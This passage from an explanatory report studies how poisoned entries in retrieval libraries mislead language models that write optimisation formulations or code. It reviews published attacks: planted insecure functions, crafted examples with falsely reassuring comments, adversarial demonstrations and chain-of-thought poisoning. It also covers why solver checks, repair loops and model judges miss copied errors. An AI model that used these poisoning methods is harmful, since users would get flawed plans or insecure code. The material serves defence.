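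Correct advice can also lead a model to make errors that the advice does not contain. Zhao and colleagues found that a model given retrieved advice about stock levels for a production-planning problem let quantities take fractional values when they had to be whole numbers. It reported 10,750 instead of 10,755. In a budgeting problem, the advice was about whole-number variables, and the model built its objective from the wrong set of figures, doubling the answer from 10,000 to 20,000. The models solved both problems without the advice.

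The largest effect of this kind appears in *COMPASS*, which retrieves modelling templates. The table gives DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with different numbers of them.

| Templates retrieved | MAMO, complex problems | OptMATH | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 40.9% | 54.0% |
| Two | 61.6% | 50.6% | 66.0% |
| Three | 59.7% | 48.8% | 61.0% |
| Four | 42.2% | 37.3% | 43.0% |

The model did worse with four templates than with none. The paper attributes the drop to noisy or mutually inconsistent templates. However, COMPASS combines the templates into a single formulation before it generates code, so the combining step may have caused some of the drop.

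*Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) tests deliberately misleading information in a related field, the design of heuristics (quick search rules that find good but not necessarily optimal solutions). The systems it describes carry knowledge from one routing problem to another. When the description of the source problem was intentionally misleading or mismatched, one knowledge-first system did worse than its bottom-up counterpart in 10 of 12 settings, and another did worse in 9 of 12. The comparison changes the search method as well as the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the false description. Still, it suggests that a false premise can steer the search before the system has tested any code.

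### Wrong labels and altered examples

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this question in work on in-context learning, usually with classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The two best-known results seem to conflict. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones and found that accuracy often fell only slightly. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and vice versa. The reversal had little effect on small models' answers, but large models adopted the reversed labels and scored worse than chance against the true ones.

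The difference between random and reversed labels explains both results. If a prompt has 16 reviews and two possible labels, random labelling gets about eight right, and the errors follow no rule. The model can still learn the format and the set of possible answers from the examples, and it can classify the new review using what it learned in training about praise and complaint. Reversing every label creates a consistent rule, which a sufficiently capable model can detect and apply even though it contradicts what the words normally mean.

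These results come from older models, and Wei and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions made it rely more on its prior knowledge. The results still suggest that one bad example has a different effect from many. A single furniture problem without a material limit is an exception among correct ones. If every furniture problem in the prompt lacks the limit, the examples show a consistent pattern, and a more capable model may be more likely than a weaker one to follow it.

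One weakness of the comparison is that a label is a single word, whereas a stored formulation supplies variables, constraints and an order in which to write them. The models Min and colleagues tested benefited from the form of the examples even when the labels were random, but in a poisoned formulation the error is part of the form.

Other researchers have attacked the wording of examples rather than their answers. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues slightly changed the text of the examples, left the user's input alone, and caused models to misclassify that input. Prompts with more examples were more vulnerable. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, He and colleagues studied prompts whose examples came from a retriever. Retrieval reduced the success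 of attacks on the user's text by about 5% but increased the success of attacks on the examples by about 2%. The team attributed the increase to overconfidence in the retrieved examples.

Their defence, DARD, adds attacked examples to the pool the retriever chooses from. It needs no retraining and reduced attack success by 15% compared with the baselines. An optimisation library could do something similar by storing awkwardly worded problems with their correct formulations. That might help a model cope with strange wording, but it wouldn't correct an example that pairs a clearly worded problem with a wrong formulation.

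### Code generation with a poisoned library

Writing code from retrieved examples is much closer to optimisation modelling. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a kind of experiment that has not been done for optimisation modelling. They used 12,053 functions from real software in C, C++, Java and Python, each in two versions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired.

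The clean library held only the repaired versions. In the main tests, the system retrieved one example for each request and gave it to a language model, which wrote the function. A second language model judged whether the function was insecure. The vulnerability rate is the share of functions judged insecure.

The researchers gave the attacker two levels of knowledge. In the easier setting, the attacker knows what the user will ask for, perhaps from a project's public plans, and adds the insecure functions most similar to that request. In the harder setting, the attacker doesn't know the requests, so they group the library's entries by similarity and add insecure functions that resemble the most typical entries in each group. A planted share of 20% means about 2,400 entries in this setting, compared with one to nine in the easier one. In both settings, the attacker doesn't know which retriever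 the system uses.

The table shows results with an embedding-based retriever. Its last row is about retrieval and doesn't describe the generated code.

| | Nothing planted | 1 planted, request known | 9 planted, request known | 20% planted, requests unknown | 100% planted, requests unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure output | 26% | 42% | 47% | 32% | 47% |
| Llama-3 8B, insecure output | 18% | 34% | 37% | 28% | 38% |
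| CodeLlama 13B, insecure output | 29% | 48% | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, insecure output | 25% | 44% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Retrieved examples that were insecure | 0% | 38% | 42% | 9% | 42% |

A single planted function had most of the effect, and eight more added only three to six percentage points. The paper's headline claim is that one poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of generated code. That figure is for CodeLlama, which already wrote insecure code 29% of the time with a clean library, so the attack added 19 points.

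These figures also allow a rough estimate of the copying factor. Each prompt contained one example, so the rise in the vulnerability rate should equal the share of prompts with an insecure example multiplied by the average effect of seeing one:

rise in insecure output = (share of prompts with an insecure example) × (effect of seeing it).

With one planted function, GPT-4o's rate rose by 16 points and 38% of its prompts contained an insecure example. An insecure example in the prompt therefore raised the rate by 0.16 / 0.38, or about 42 points. For CodeLlama, the increase was 0.19 / 0.38, or 50 points. When the attacker planted a counterpart for every entry, the same calculation gives increases of between 48 and 60 points for the four models. These increases are relative to a clean library, so they exclude the flaws that models produce by themselves.

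The calculation does not work when few prompts contain an insecure example. In the 20% setting, only 9% of Llama-3's prompts had one, but its rate rose by 10 points, more than copying could explain even if the model copied every time. Something else, perhaps inconsistent judging, must have moved the rates by at least a few points. The judge was right on 72–84% of the samples the researchers checked by hand, depending on the programming language.

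The choice of retriever made a large difference. With BM25, which compares words instead of embeddings, one planted function reached only 5% of prompts, and GPT-4o's vulnerability rate rose from 27% to 30%. But BM25 was also far worse at finding useful code, ranking the right function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for the embedding-based retriever.

With five planted functions per request, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from one to three raised the average vulnerability rate from 46% to 49%, because many of the added examples were also planted functions.

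Lin and colleagues also compared types of flaw, counting only requests that had retrieved insecure code. Missing protection against forged web requests appeared in 79% of outputs, and missing permission checks appeared in 71%. A missing constraint is similar, because the reader has to notice that something isn't there. But omissions don't always carry over so readily, since code that accepted dangerous file uploads, which also lacks a check, appeared in only 36% of outputs. There is no baseline for each flaw, so the models may have produced some of the 79% even without the insecure examples.

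The attack barely changed how closely the generated code resembled the correct function. GPT-4o's similarity score was 0.75 with a clean library and 0.74 with nine planted functions. A developer who tested whether the code worked would probably have noticed nothing wrong, much as a manager might accept a production plan without noticing an error in it.

### An example written for the request

An attacker who can only choose from existing flaws may not find one that fits the request. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, therefore wrote their own. They turned 85 secure functions into versions that did the same job but contained a chosen weakness, and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. They planted one version for each expected request in a library of 12,053 secure functions, so planted entries made up 0.7% of the total.

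The retriever put each of the 85 planted functions among the three examples in the prompt for its corresponding request. Success here means that the planted function was in the prompt and the selected weakness appeared in the output.

| Model | Successes out of 85 | Successes with security guidance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 (80%) | 34 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 (93%) | 60 (71%) |
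| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 (80%) | 51 (60%) |

With secure functions in place of the planted ones, Code Llama still produced the selected weakness 25 times out of 85. It did so 77 times when the planted functions had altered code but no false comments, and 79 times when they had both. The altered code therefore caused nearly all of the increase, so a flawed optimisation example wouldn't need a reassuring comment to mislead a model.

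The difference between 25 and 77 is 61 percentage points, somewhat more than the estimates from Lin and colleagues' data. The effect varied greatly with the type of weakness. Poor input validation went from none of 10 outputs to all 10, while unsafe handling of stored data objects went only from three to five. The team suggests that models often replace the unsafe handling with a safer alternative. If so, training can prevent a model from copying a weakness in an example.

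Qwen's outputs scored 0.594 for similarity to the planted functions but only 0.169 for similarity to the secure functions they were based on. If each pair of functions differed by only a line or two, the scores could hardly be so far apart. Many of the planted versions were probably rewritten more thoroughly, and some of the 61 points may come from those other changes.

The totals also depend on the judge. When Gadey and colleagues had a different language model assess Qwen's answers, it found the weakness in all 85 instead of 68. They kept the stricter judge for their main results.

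Two further tests show how closely the planted function has to match the request. When the researchers reworded the requests, Code Llama still reproduced the weakness in 78 of 85 cases. They then tried 50 programming tasks that the attack hadn't anticipated. Planted functions were retrieved into the prompt for eight of these tasks, and the output was insecure in six of the eight. Eight cases are too few for a firm rate (the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 93%), and some of the six outputs might have been insecure without the planted functions. Still, this is the only one of these results in which a planted example influenced a task it wasn't written for. An optimisation library would normally use its examples this way, because two companies rarely have the same problem.

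### Planted reasoning and newer models

Some libraries store both an answer and the reasoning behind it. Dong and colleagues' attack on agent memory, described earlier, worked by getting faulty reasoning into the record. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They argue that such models are harder to fool with a bare false statement, so their attack places the false claim in text that imitates the model's own style of reasoning. The model may then treat that text as its own earlier work.

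That experiment used question answering, but a library that stores modelling steps gives an attacker a similar opportunity. For example, a stored solution to the make-or-buy problem could explain that the production line is already running and so needs no yes/no variable. The solution would then give a model a justification for the missing link as well as a pattern to copy. That justification might even be true for the company in the stored example but not for the new one.

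Neither code study shows how a current reasoning model would behave. Lin and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, while Gadey and colleagues used open models of 9 to 16 billion parameters with their built-in reasoning switched off. A stronger model could use its reasoning steps to compare the example with the request and notice a missing constraint. But it could also be better at inferring and following the example's pattern, as Wei and colleagues' large models were.

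There is some evidence that reasoning models use what they retrieve. In *COMPASS*, retrieved templates raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MAMO's complex problems from 57.3% to 66.8%, and on the easy ones from 80.8% to 90.4%. A model that benefits this much from good templates could plausibly copy errors from bad ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that the newer models they tested usually acted on a false memory about how to carry out a task when it appeared in the prompt for a related subject.

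### How far the code results apply to formulations

The main reason to expect similar copying in optimisation is that programmers and managers leave the same sort of thing out of their requests. Someone who asks for a function that downloads a log file doesn't usually add that it must refuse to open other files. Likewise, the make-or-buy manager had no reason to mention the on/off link. In both cases the model has to supply the missing rule, and it can copy one from the example.

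Models also seem to learn things from worked solutions that they don't learn from explanations alone. Kong and colleagues tested this in AlphaOPT by removing the examples from its stored lessons while keeping the explanations. Accuracy on MAMO's complex problems fell from 76.5% to 58.8%. That is a drop from 26 correct answers to 20 on a test of only 34 problems, but accuracy also fell on the other five benchmarks.

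The main reason to expect less copying is that the manager's text often contradicts the error, as with the workshop's board limit. The code studies provide little evidence about such contradictions, because the user's request fit both the secure and the insecure version.

The test with security guidance is a partial substitute, since it added relevant rules to the prompt. The guidance halved the attack's success with Qwen and cut it by about a quarter with the other two models. Code Llama still produced the weakness in 60 cases, more than twice as many as it had with secure examples and no guidance. Stating a rule therefore helps, but a model may still copy the example. A plain limit in the manager's own request could well work better than general security advice, because the model has been asked to satisfy that request.

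Training may also protect models against poisoned examples better in optimisation than in programming. Public code contains many insecure practices, so an insecure example can strengthen a tendency that the model already has. Textbook formulations of standard problems are mostly sound, so a model that has seen thousands of production problems with "less than or equal" limits may be less likely to copy one with the sign reversed. This is an inference, and it would apply less to unusual problems or to a company's private conventions, which the model could know only from the library.

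Applying a figure like 50 points to every kind of formulation error would therefore be a mistake. The code studies are a reasonable guide to conventions that the request leaves unstated, but they probably overstate the risk for errors that the request plainly contradicts.

### Where copying is likeliest

A wrong example should matter most for the unstated conventions that models are already unsure about, and studies of ordinary mistakes give some idea of which those are. Kong and colleagues found that models err more often in the mathematics than in the code, especially when modelling conventions are implicit. Two-thirds of AlphaOPT's general lessons on formulation concern how to define variables. The table combines findings like these with the mistakes that Chen and colleagues saw repeatedly, and its last column is a judgement rather than a measurement.

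| Part of the formulation | What the request usually says | A common mistake without any attack | Likely influence of a wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective sense | States it, as in "cheapest" or "most profitable" | Uncommon compared with faulty constraints | Weak |
| Limits on resources | Gives the amount available | Leaving out a capacity limit | Weak if the limit is clear, stronger in a long description |
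| Variable types | Implies them, if it mentions them at all | Requiring whole numbers when fractions are allowed | Moderate to strong |
| Balance equations | Gives the quantities but not the equation | Swapping the signs of what flows in and out | Strong |
| Linking constraints | Gives the cost but not the link | Leaving out the link | Strong |

Some systems deliberately use examples to fill these gaps. *Opt-Verifier* refers the model to similar standard problems so that it can identify constraints that the text only implies. In one case, the model at first missed the constraints that balance flow through a network. This use of examples is sensible, but if an example were wrong, the model would be relying on it where the user's text offers no correction.

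Suppose a company has 20 pumps in stock and must deliver 50 in January and 60 in February. A pump costs £12 to make in January and £10 in February. The manager gives the language model all these numbers but doesn't say that stock can't fall below zero, because that seems too obvious to mention. With that rule, the cheapest plan makes 30 pumps in January and 60 in February, for £960. If the model copies an example that applies the rule only to the final month, its formulation still includes every number from the request correctly, but the solver's plan makes nothing in January and 90 pumps in February, for £900. Stock at the end of January is then minus 30, which means customers are 30 pumps short.

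Models also differ in where they are weak. *OR-License* (2026) examined the errors that eleven models made in complete operations-research projects, and formulation errors were prominent across them. Missing or wrong static constraints made up 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors. Of Grok 4.6's errors, 69.0% concerned objectives and preferences or the handling of uncertainty. Errors in how one period leads to the next made up 28.7% of Hy4 Preview's. If models rely on examples most where they are weakest, the same poisoned example could regularly mislead one of these models and have little effect on another.

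## Would the solver or the pipeline's checks notice?

The solver would not flag a copied error as long as the faulty problem still has an optimal solution. The checks around the solver catch some of these errors, but each misses some. One of the more promising checks changes the numbers in a problem and solves it again. In the pump factory example, it would expose a missing labour limit but not a reversed contract.

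### What a proof of optimality covers

A generated program first has to compile and run, and every faulty version of the pump factory would do both. A poisoned example may even help a program pass this check, because the example's own code works. In SyntAGM, retrieved examples made programs much less likely to crash.

The solver then reports a status, and AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues note that "unbounded" may mean the formulation is missing a constraint. However, the solver won't report "unbounded" if any other constraint still limits the profit.

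An "optimal" result is more than an opinion, because the solver can prove it. In the correct pump factory, multiply the machine limit and the labour limit by 10 each and add them:

10(2x + y) + 10(x + y) = 30x + 20y ≤ 10 × 100 + 10 × 80 = 1,800.

The middle expression is the factory's profit, so no permitted plan can earn more than £1,800. The plan for 20 pumps and 60 valves earns exactly that, so it is optimal. Solvers compute these multipliers, known as dual values, as a normal part of solving a problem.

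Now take the version that leaves out the labour limit. Multiply the machine limit by 20 and subtract 10 times the contract, x ≥ 10:

20(2x + y) − 10x = 30x + 20y ≤ 20 × 100 − 10 × 10 = 1,900.

This proof is just as valid, but it leaves out labour because the program does. A certificate of optimality shows that a plan is optimal under the program's constraints, whether or not those constraints match the manager's request. A second solver running the same program would also return £1,900.

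### Repair loops

When a program crashes or has no optimal solution, Lian and colleagues' system, ReLoop, returns the error to the language model up to three times. If the problem is infeasible, it also finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints and lists them in the prompt. If the problem is unbounded, it lists the variables that can grow without limit.

The repair step is better at getting programs to return a plan than at making the plan correct. On the team's 190 retail problems, it raised the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs that returned a feasible plan from 53.2% to 97.4%, or about 84 more programs. The share with the correct optimum rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, or about four more. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 11 more programs returned a plan and the number of correct answers didn't change.

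A repair loop can also do harm, because "infeasible" is sometimes the right answer, as it would be if the pump factory's contract were for 60 pumps. ReLoop would still prompt for new code, and the easiest way to make the program run would be to drop the contract constraint. If the prompt also contained a poisoned example with no contract constraint, as it could in a system like SyntAGM, which shows its examples again during revision, the model would have that omission to copy. This last step is an inference, since Lian and colleagues didn't test poisoned examples.

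### Asking the model to check its own work

ReLoop also tries to prevent errors before any code runs. A single prompt takes the language model through four stages:

1. Identify the objective, decisions, constraints and data in the request.
2. Write the mathematics, and decide for each variable whether it can take fractional values. The prompt suggests practical questions, such as whether anyone can order 2.7 pallets.
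3. Write the solver code, reading the numbers from a separate data dictionary where possible.
4. Compare the code with the request and fix anything missing.

With Claude Opus 4.6, this staged prompt raised accuracy on the retail problems from 22.6% to 31.1%. It corrected 20 answers but introduced four new errors. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, but far more of its programs failed to run, which is why the repair step had so much to recover. For a model that other researchers had trained specially for optimisation, the staged prompt lowered accuracy on MAMO's complex problems from 56.2% to 30.0%, apparently because the stages clashed with the format it had learned. The team didn't test the final self-check separately from the other three stages, so these results don't show how much the check contributed.

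OptiMUS-0.3 makes self-review a larger part of its design. Its reflective prompts instruct the language model to evaluate and correct its output and rate its confidence. When confidence is low, the system can pass the work to a stronger model or ask the user. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues ran an ablation study of the system's components and report that reflective correction improves performance.

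Self-review should help most when the error contradicts the request. The pump factory's manager wrote "80 labour hours", so a model that rereads the request has a good chance of noticing that its code has no labour limit. The make-or-buy request doesn't include the on/off link, so a model reviewing its code the same way could find every stated number there and approve it.

The confidence score may also miss a poisoned example, because a model that has just followed a clear worked example may be more confident than one that had to invent the constraint. Confident answers are never sent to the stronger model or the user for review. OptiMUS-0.3 doesn't test this effect, but it would be consistent with the overconfidence that Yu, He and colleagues suspected when retrieved examples made their models easier to mislead.

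Lian and colleagues are sceptical of self-review in general, arguing that a model has the same blind spots when it reviews its formulation as when it wrote it. They cite Huang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), which found self-correction unreliable without outside feedback. They propose getting that feedback from the solver.

### Changing the numbers and solving again

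ReLoop's behavioural tests are based on the idea that if a limit constrains a plan, an extreme change to it should change the answer. The language model reads the request and lists up to 10 constraints and 10 costs or revenues that the formulation should contain. ReLoop then changes the number behind each one and solves the problem again. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and other numbers by 0.01.

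If z is the original optimal value and z′ the new one, ReLoop calculates

r = |z′ − z| / |z|.

A change below 5% produces a warning that the constraint or term is probably missing, and the language model tries to repair it. ReLoop records a change between 5% and 30% as uncertain and takes no action. A larger change counts as a pass. An infeasible result also counts as a pass when the test concerns a constraint, because the changed number has clearly had an effect.

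The table applies these rules to the pump factory's errors. The calculations assume that the language model correctly lists every limit and price in the request.

| Error in the formulation | Most revealing change | Reported profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour limit missing | Labour from 80 hours to 0.08 | £1,900, then £1,900 | Warning |
| Contract missing | Contract from 10 pumps to 1,000 | £1,800, then £1,800 | Warning |
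| Machine limit reversed | Machine time from 100 hours to 0.1 | £2,400, then £2,400 | Warning |
| Contract reversed, x ≤ 10 | Contract from 10 pumps to 1,000 | £1,700, then £1,800 | Uncertain, no repair |
| Minimise instead of maximise | Valve profit from £20 to £2,000 | £300, then £300 | Warning, but about the wrong fault |

The missing contract is the most encouraging case, because smaller changes could fail to reveal this latent error. A contract for 1,000 pumps reveals it, because the correct formulation would have become infeasible and this one did not.

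The test can also catch an error in a rule that the user left out of the request. The make-or-buy manager doesn't mention the on/off link but does give the fixed cost, say £100. In the correct formulation, cutting that cost to 10p would lower the total from £260 to about £160. With the link reversed, the total never includes the fixed cost, so it stays at £160 and triggers a warning.

ReLoop misses the reversed contract because it measures only the size of the change in the optimum. The direction of the change would reveal the error, since tightening a constraint in a maximisation problem can never raise the optimum, and loosening one can never lower it. When the contract rises from 10 pumps to 15, the correct formulation still gives a profit of £1,800. With the reversed constraint, profit rises from £1,700 to £1,750 even though the contract is stricter.

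Checking the direction of the change in profit also helps with the machine limit. Raising the limit from 100 hours to 110 should raise profit from £1,800 to £1,900. With the limit reversed, profit stays at £2,400, and at 170 hours the problem becomes infeasible, even though extra machine time shouldn't make production impossible. This check doesn't catch a missing labour limit, because 10 more machine hours still raise profit, from £1,900 to £2,100. Only changing the labour figure exposes that error.

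Some errors pass every test. An M of 50 in the make-or-buy problem produces no warning, because every cost and the demand still affect the answer. The pump maker's model, which lets stock fall to minus 30 in January, also produces no warning, because the rule that stock can't be negative has no number in the request to change. Lian and colleagues say their method can't find some errors, including wrong coefficients and structures missing entirely from the formulation.

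### Finding a fault and fixing it

Lian and colleagues report accuracy after repair rather than the share of faulty formulations the tests flagged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers as they added each part of ReLoop.

| | Claude Opus 4.6, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2, retail | Claude Opus 4.6, MAMO complex | DeepSeek-V3.2, MAMO complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 22.6% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
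| Staged prompt | 31.1% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Staged prompt and repair of failed runs | 31.1% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| All of these and behavioural tests | 31.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

On MAMO, the behavioural tests corrected 11 of Claude's wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong. They made no difference to strict accuracy on the retail problems. The team explains that MAMO's errors tend to be single missing pieces, while on the retail problems the models often built a different problem whose answers still responded sensibly to changes.

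A copied error that changes one constraint in an otherwise sound formulation is more like the MAMO case. That is good reason to think such tests would help against poisoned examples, though nobody has tried them for that purpose.

ReLoop made silent errors more common on the retail problems. With direct generation, 49.5% of Claude's programs returned a feasible plan with the wrong optimum. With the full system, every program returned a plan, and the share with the wrong optimum rose to 68.9%. Many programs that would have crashed under direct generation now returned a wrong plan, so a manager would no longer have a crash to warn them of the error.

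A safeguard in the repair step could also discard a correct repair. After each repair, ReLoop compares the new optimal value with the old one and reverts to the old code if they differ by more than 4%, to stop a bad repair from damaging a good program. But restoring the pump factory's labour limit would lower the reported profit from £1,900 to £1,800, a change of 5.3%, and restoring the make-or-buy link would raise the cost from £160 to £260, a change of 62.5%. Under the rule as the paper describes it, ReLoop would undo both repairs. The warning would remain in its diagnostics, so a person who read them could still act on it.

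The rule works better for latent errors, because restoring the missing contract leaves the profit at £1,800. If the software is as strict as the paper describes, the 11 answers corrected on MAMO were probably mostly close to the right value already.

### Using another model as a judge

OptArgus, developed by Li and colleagues, compares the problem description, the formulation and the solver code instead of testing how the finished model behaves. It looks for formulations that don't match the description, for example because "exactly two" has become "at most two", and for code that doesn't match the formulation, for example because it omits a constraint.

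The team's operations-research experts sorted these errors into 83 types in four categories. OptArgus has a specialist agent for each category, and a coordinating agent selects which ones examine each case. The specialists can cross-check one another's findings when an error spans categories. Fixed rules then remove duplicate findings and rank the rest. If no findings remain, OptArgus reports nothing.

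Li and colleagues compared it with a single prompt that used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same list of error types. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the 6,292 formulations that language models wrote.

| Category | Types | Example | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | A sign error reverses the goal | 0.404 | 0.541 |
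| Variables | 18 | A count of whole items can be fractional | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Constraints | 31 | A rule is weaker than the request | 0.504 | 0.579 |
| Implementation | 16 | The code omits a constraint | 0.294 | 0.431 |
| Any error | 83 | | 0.521 | 0.617 |

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.617 would mean that OptArgus found about 62% of the faulty formulations and that about 62% of its alarms were justified. That would be useful for deciding what a person should read first, but not for approving plans automatically.

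In a second test, which comes closer to a copied error, the team inserted one known error into each of a set of correct formulations, producing 1,266 cases. OptArgus's first finding named the right category in 76.7% of them and the exact type in 40.3%, compared with 72.3% and 33.9% for the single prompt. OptArgus therefore reported an error in at least 76.7% of cases, and even a wrong label could lead a reader to the faulty line.

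The two methods differed most in their false alarm rates. On 484 formulations that experts had confirmed as correct, the single prompt reported an error in 51.7% and OptArgus in 14.7%. People soon stop reading the alarms from a checker that flags half of all correct formulations. In a repair loop, a false alarm can also lead to changes in a formulation that was right.

### If the judge reads the same example

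A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. If two judges each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% still get past both.

Neither Lian's team nor Li's tested a judge with a poisoned example, so the rest of this argument is inference. The danger is greatest when the judge receives the whole prompt that the first model used, including the retrieved examples. The pump factory formulation and the stored factory example would then both lack a labour limit, and the judge could treat their agreement as evidence that the formulation is right. It might even flag a correct labour limit as a mistake because the example lacks one, and a repair loop would then add the error to a formulation that had avoided it.

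OptArgus avoids this problem because its inputs don't include the retrieved examples. ReLoop's behavioural tests are also partly protected. The language model uses the request to list what the formulation should contain, and running the solver shows whether each item has any effect. But the same model writes both the list and the formulation. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the two could therefore fail together, and they leave checking with a different model to future work. If a pipeline included a poisoned example in the prompt for the list, the list could omit the same constraint as the formulation, and ReLoop would not test for it.

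Hiding the examples from the judge would force it to rely on its training to infer constraints that a request only implies. That training may be enough for a standard stock equation but not for a company's private conventions.

To settle much of this, researchers could give a judge the same faulty formulation with the poisoned example, with a corrected version of that example, and with no example, then compare how often it reports an error. They would need to repeat this with correct formulations to see whether the poisoned example also causes false alarms.

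### Why ordinary errors hide planted ones

A manager's new request has no reference optimum to check against, and a formulation that matches a reference optimum can still contain an error. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) compared each generated formulation with a reference formulation, constraint by constraint. They gave four problems to GPT-5 and two small open models, using six prompts for each.

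Going by the paper's tables, 53 of the 72 runs matched the reference optimum, but 12 of those 53 missed at least one constraint. GPT-5 matched the optimum in all 24 of its runs but missed constraints in five. In one run on a diet problem, it reproduced only 40% of the constraints. In four of six runs on an aircraft-landing problem, it reproduced 75%, missing some of the rules that keep planes apart.

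Some of the 12 omissions were harmless, such as not stating that food quantities can't be negative, but a missing separation rule could matter as soon as the timetable changed. Four problems are too few to estimate a general rate. ReLoop's accuracy figures rely on the same comparison with a known value, so some answers it counts as correct may also contain latent errors.

Newer, more capable models still make many mistakes without any attack. *OR-License* tested eleven of them on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, with five runs per model on each task. Hidden programs checked whether the submitted plans obeyed the client's rules. Grok 4.6 did best, passing every check in 88.4% of its runs and breaking a rule or failing to deliver in the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol passed in 84.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 77.4% and the weakest model, Hy3, in 45.2%. These tasks are harder than textbook problems, and the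 failures came from implementation faults as well as wrong formulations.

A poisoned example is hard to recognise from a single bad plan because ordinary errors also produce bad plans. Suppose a hypothetical company generates 1,000 formulations, of which 700 are correct, 290 contain ordinary errors and 10 contain an error copied from a poisoned example. If a detector flags 76.7% of the faulty formulations and 14.7% of the correct ones, as OptArgus did in its controlled tests, it raises about 333 alarms, of which about eight come from the poisoned example. An analyst who investigated one of those eight and found a missing labour limit would reasonably blame the language model and correct the formulation, leaving the poisoned example in the library.

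The cause becomes visible only across many queries. If models leave out labour limits in 20% of furniture problems anyway, and a poisoned example raises that to 60%, five affected queries would produce about three omissions instead of one, which could easily be chance. Fifty would produce about 30 instead of 10, too large a difference to be chance. But if the pipeline retrieves the example twice a month, reaching 50 queries would take about two years. Someone would also have to inspect the constraints in each formulation and know which examples the model had seen.

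### What a person could check

A manager who needed a language model to write the algebra is unlikely to catch errors when asked to approve it. OptiMUS-0.3's web application marks the parts in which the model has low confidence and lets the user edit them, but it would not mark an error that the model had copied confidently. Experts also miss errors, as the faults in published benchmarks show.

Questions about the plan may work better, because a client can often say whether a concrete plan makes sense without understanding the formulation behind it. *OR-License* let its models question a simulated client at any time, and they asked between 86.7% and 98.3% of their questions before writing any solver code. Between 10.6% and 37.0% of those early questions led to a confirmed fix for a specific problem. The figure was about 56% for questions that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked once it had a partial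 solution, and 71% for questions that Hy4 Preview asked once it had a complete solution that had not yet passed its own checks. Late questions were few and tended to concern problems the model had already noticed, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking later is better.

For the pump factory, the software could use the original request to calculate how much of each resource the plan uses. If it reported that the plan needs 90 labour hours and the factory has 80, anyone would see the problem. The hidden programs in *OR-License* similarly test the plan itself against the client's rules. Such a check is independent only if it takes those rules from the request or the client, not from the generated formulation.

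This kind of check can't detect a plan that obeys every rule but earns too little, such as the 10 pumps and 70 valves that result from the reversed contract. A manager could catch such a plan by comparing it with one the factory has already used. If 20 pumps and 60 valves met all the limits last week and the limits haven't changed, that plan still earns £1,800. If the solver reports £1,700 as the best possible profit, it must be solving the wrong problem.

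## How can the example library be protected?

Stopping a poisoned example takes the least work before it enters the library, because an admission check runs once per example and later defences run on every query. However, researchers have mostly measured the later defences, and mostly in question answering. The case for admission checks rests on how often each defence runs and on what the known attacks need to work.

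### Who can write to the library

Dong and colleagues' attack on agent memory depended on the agents saving ordinary users' queries as examples and on all users sharing one memory. A planning tool doesn't need either feature. If only a few named editors can add or change examples, nobody can plant one through a query. Giving each department its own library prevents a bad example in one from reaching the others.

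Both measures have drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues' OptiSkill was less accurate with a fixed library than with one that added new examples after checking them. It was least accurate with a library that accepted every new example, so a company that can't check new examples would do better to stop adding them.

Each department's separate library is smaller than a shared one, which makes it easier to poison from the inside. A poisoned furniture example competes with fewer correct ones, so the retriever picks it more often, although it can mislead only that department. A sensible compromise is a shared collection that experts have reviewed and nobody can edit in daily use, plus private additions that the retriever uses only for one department's requests.

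None of this stops a dishonest editor, or someone else using an editor's account. Requiring a second person to approve each change helps, and so does keeping a provenance record of who wrote each example, where it came from, who approved it and which tests it passed. If an example turns out to be wrong, the owner can use the record to find everything else from the same source, though the record can't show that a formulation is right.

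The record can also include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from an example's contents. If the pipeline recomputes the fingerprint before using an example and skips the example when the fingerprint has changed, nobody can alter an approved example unnoticed. This blocks the attack in which someone replaces correct content that already ranks first for the targeted requests. The owner has to keep the fingerprints where the editors can't change them.

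### Re-solving each example with other numbers

A pump factory example stored without its contract constraint can still match its reference optimum. Re-solving it with several data sets reveals the omission only if the contract changes the optimum for at least one of them. The reviewer should therefore choose data sets so that each constraint changes the optimum at least once.

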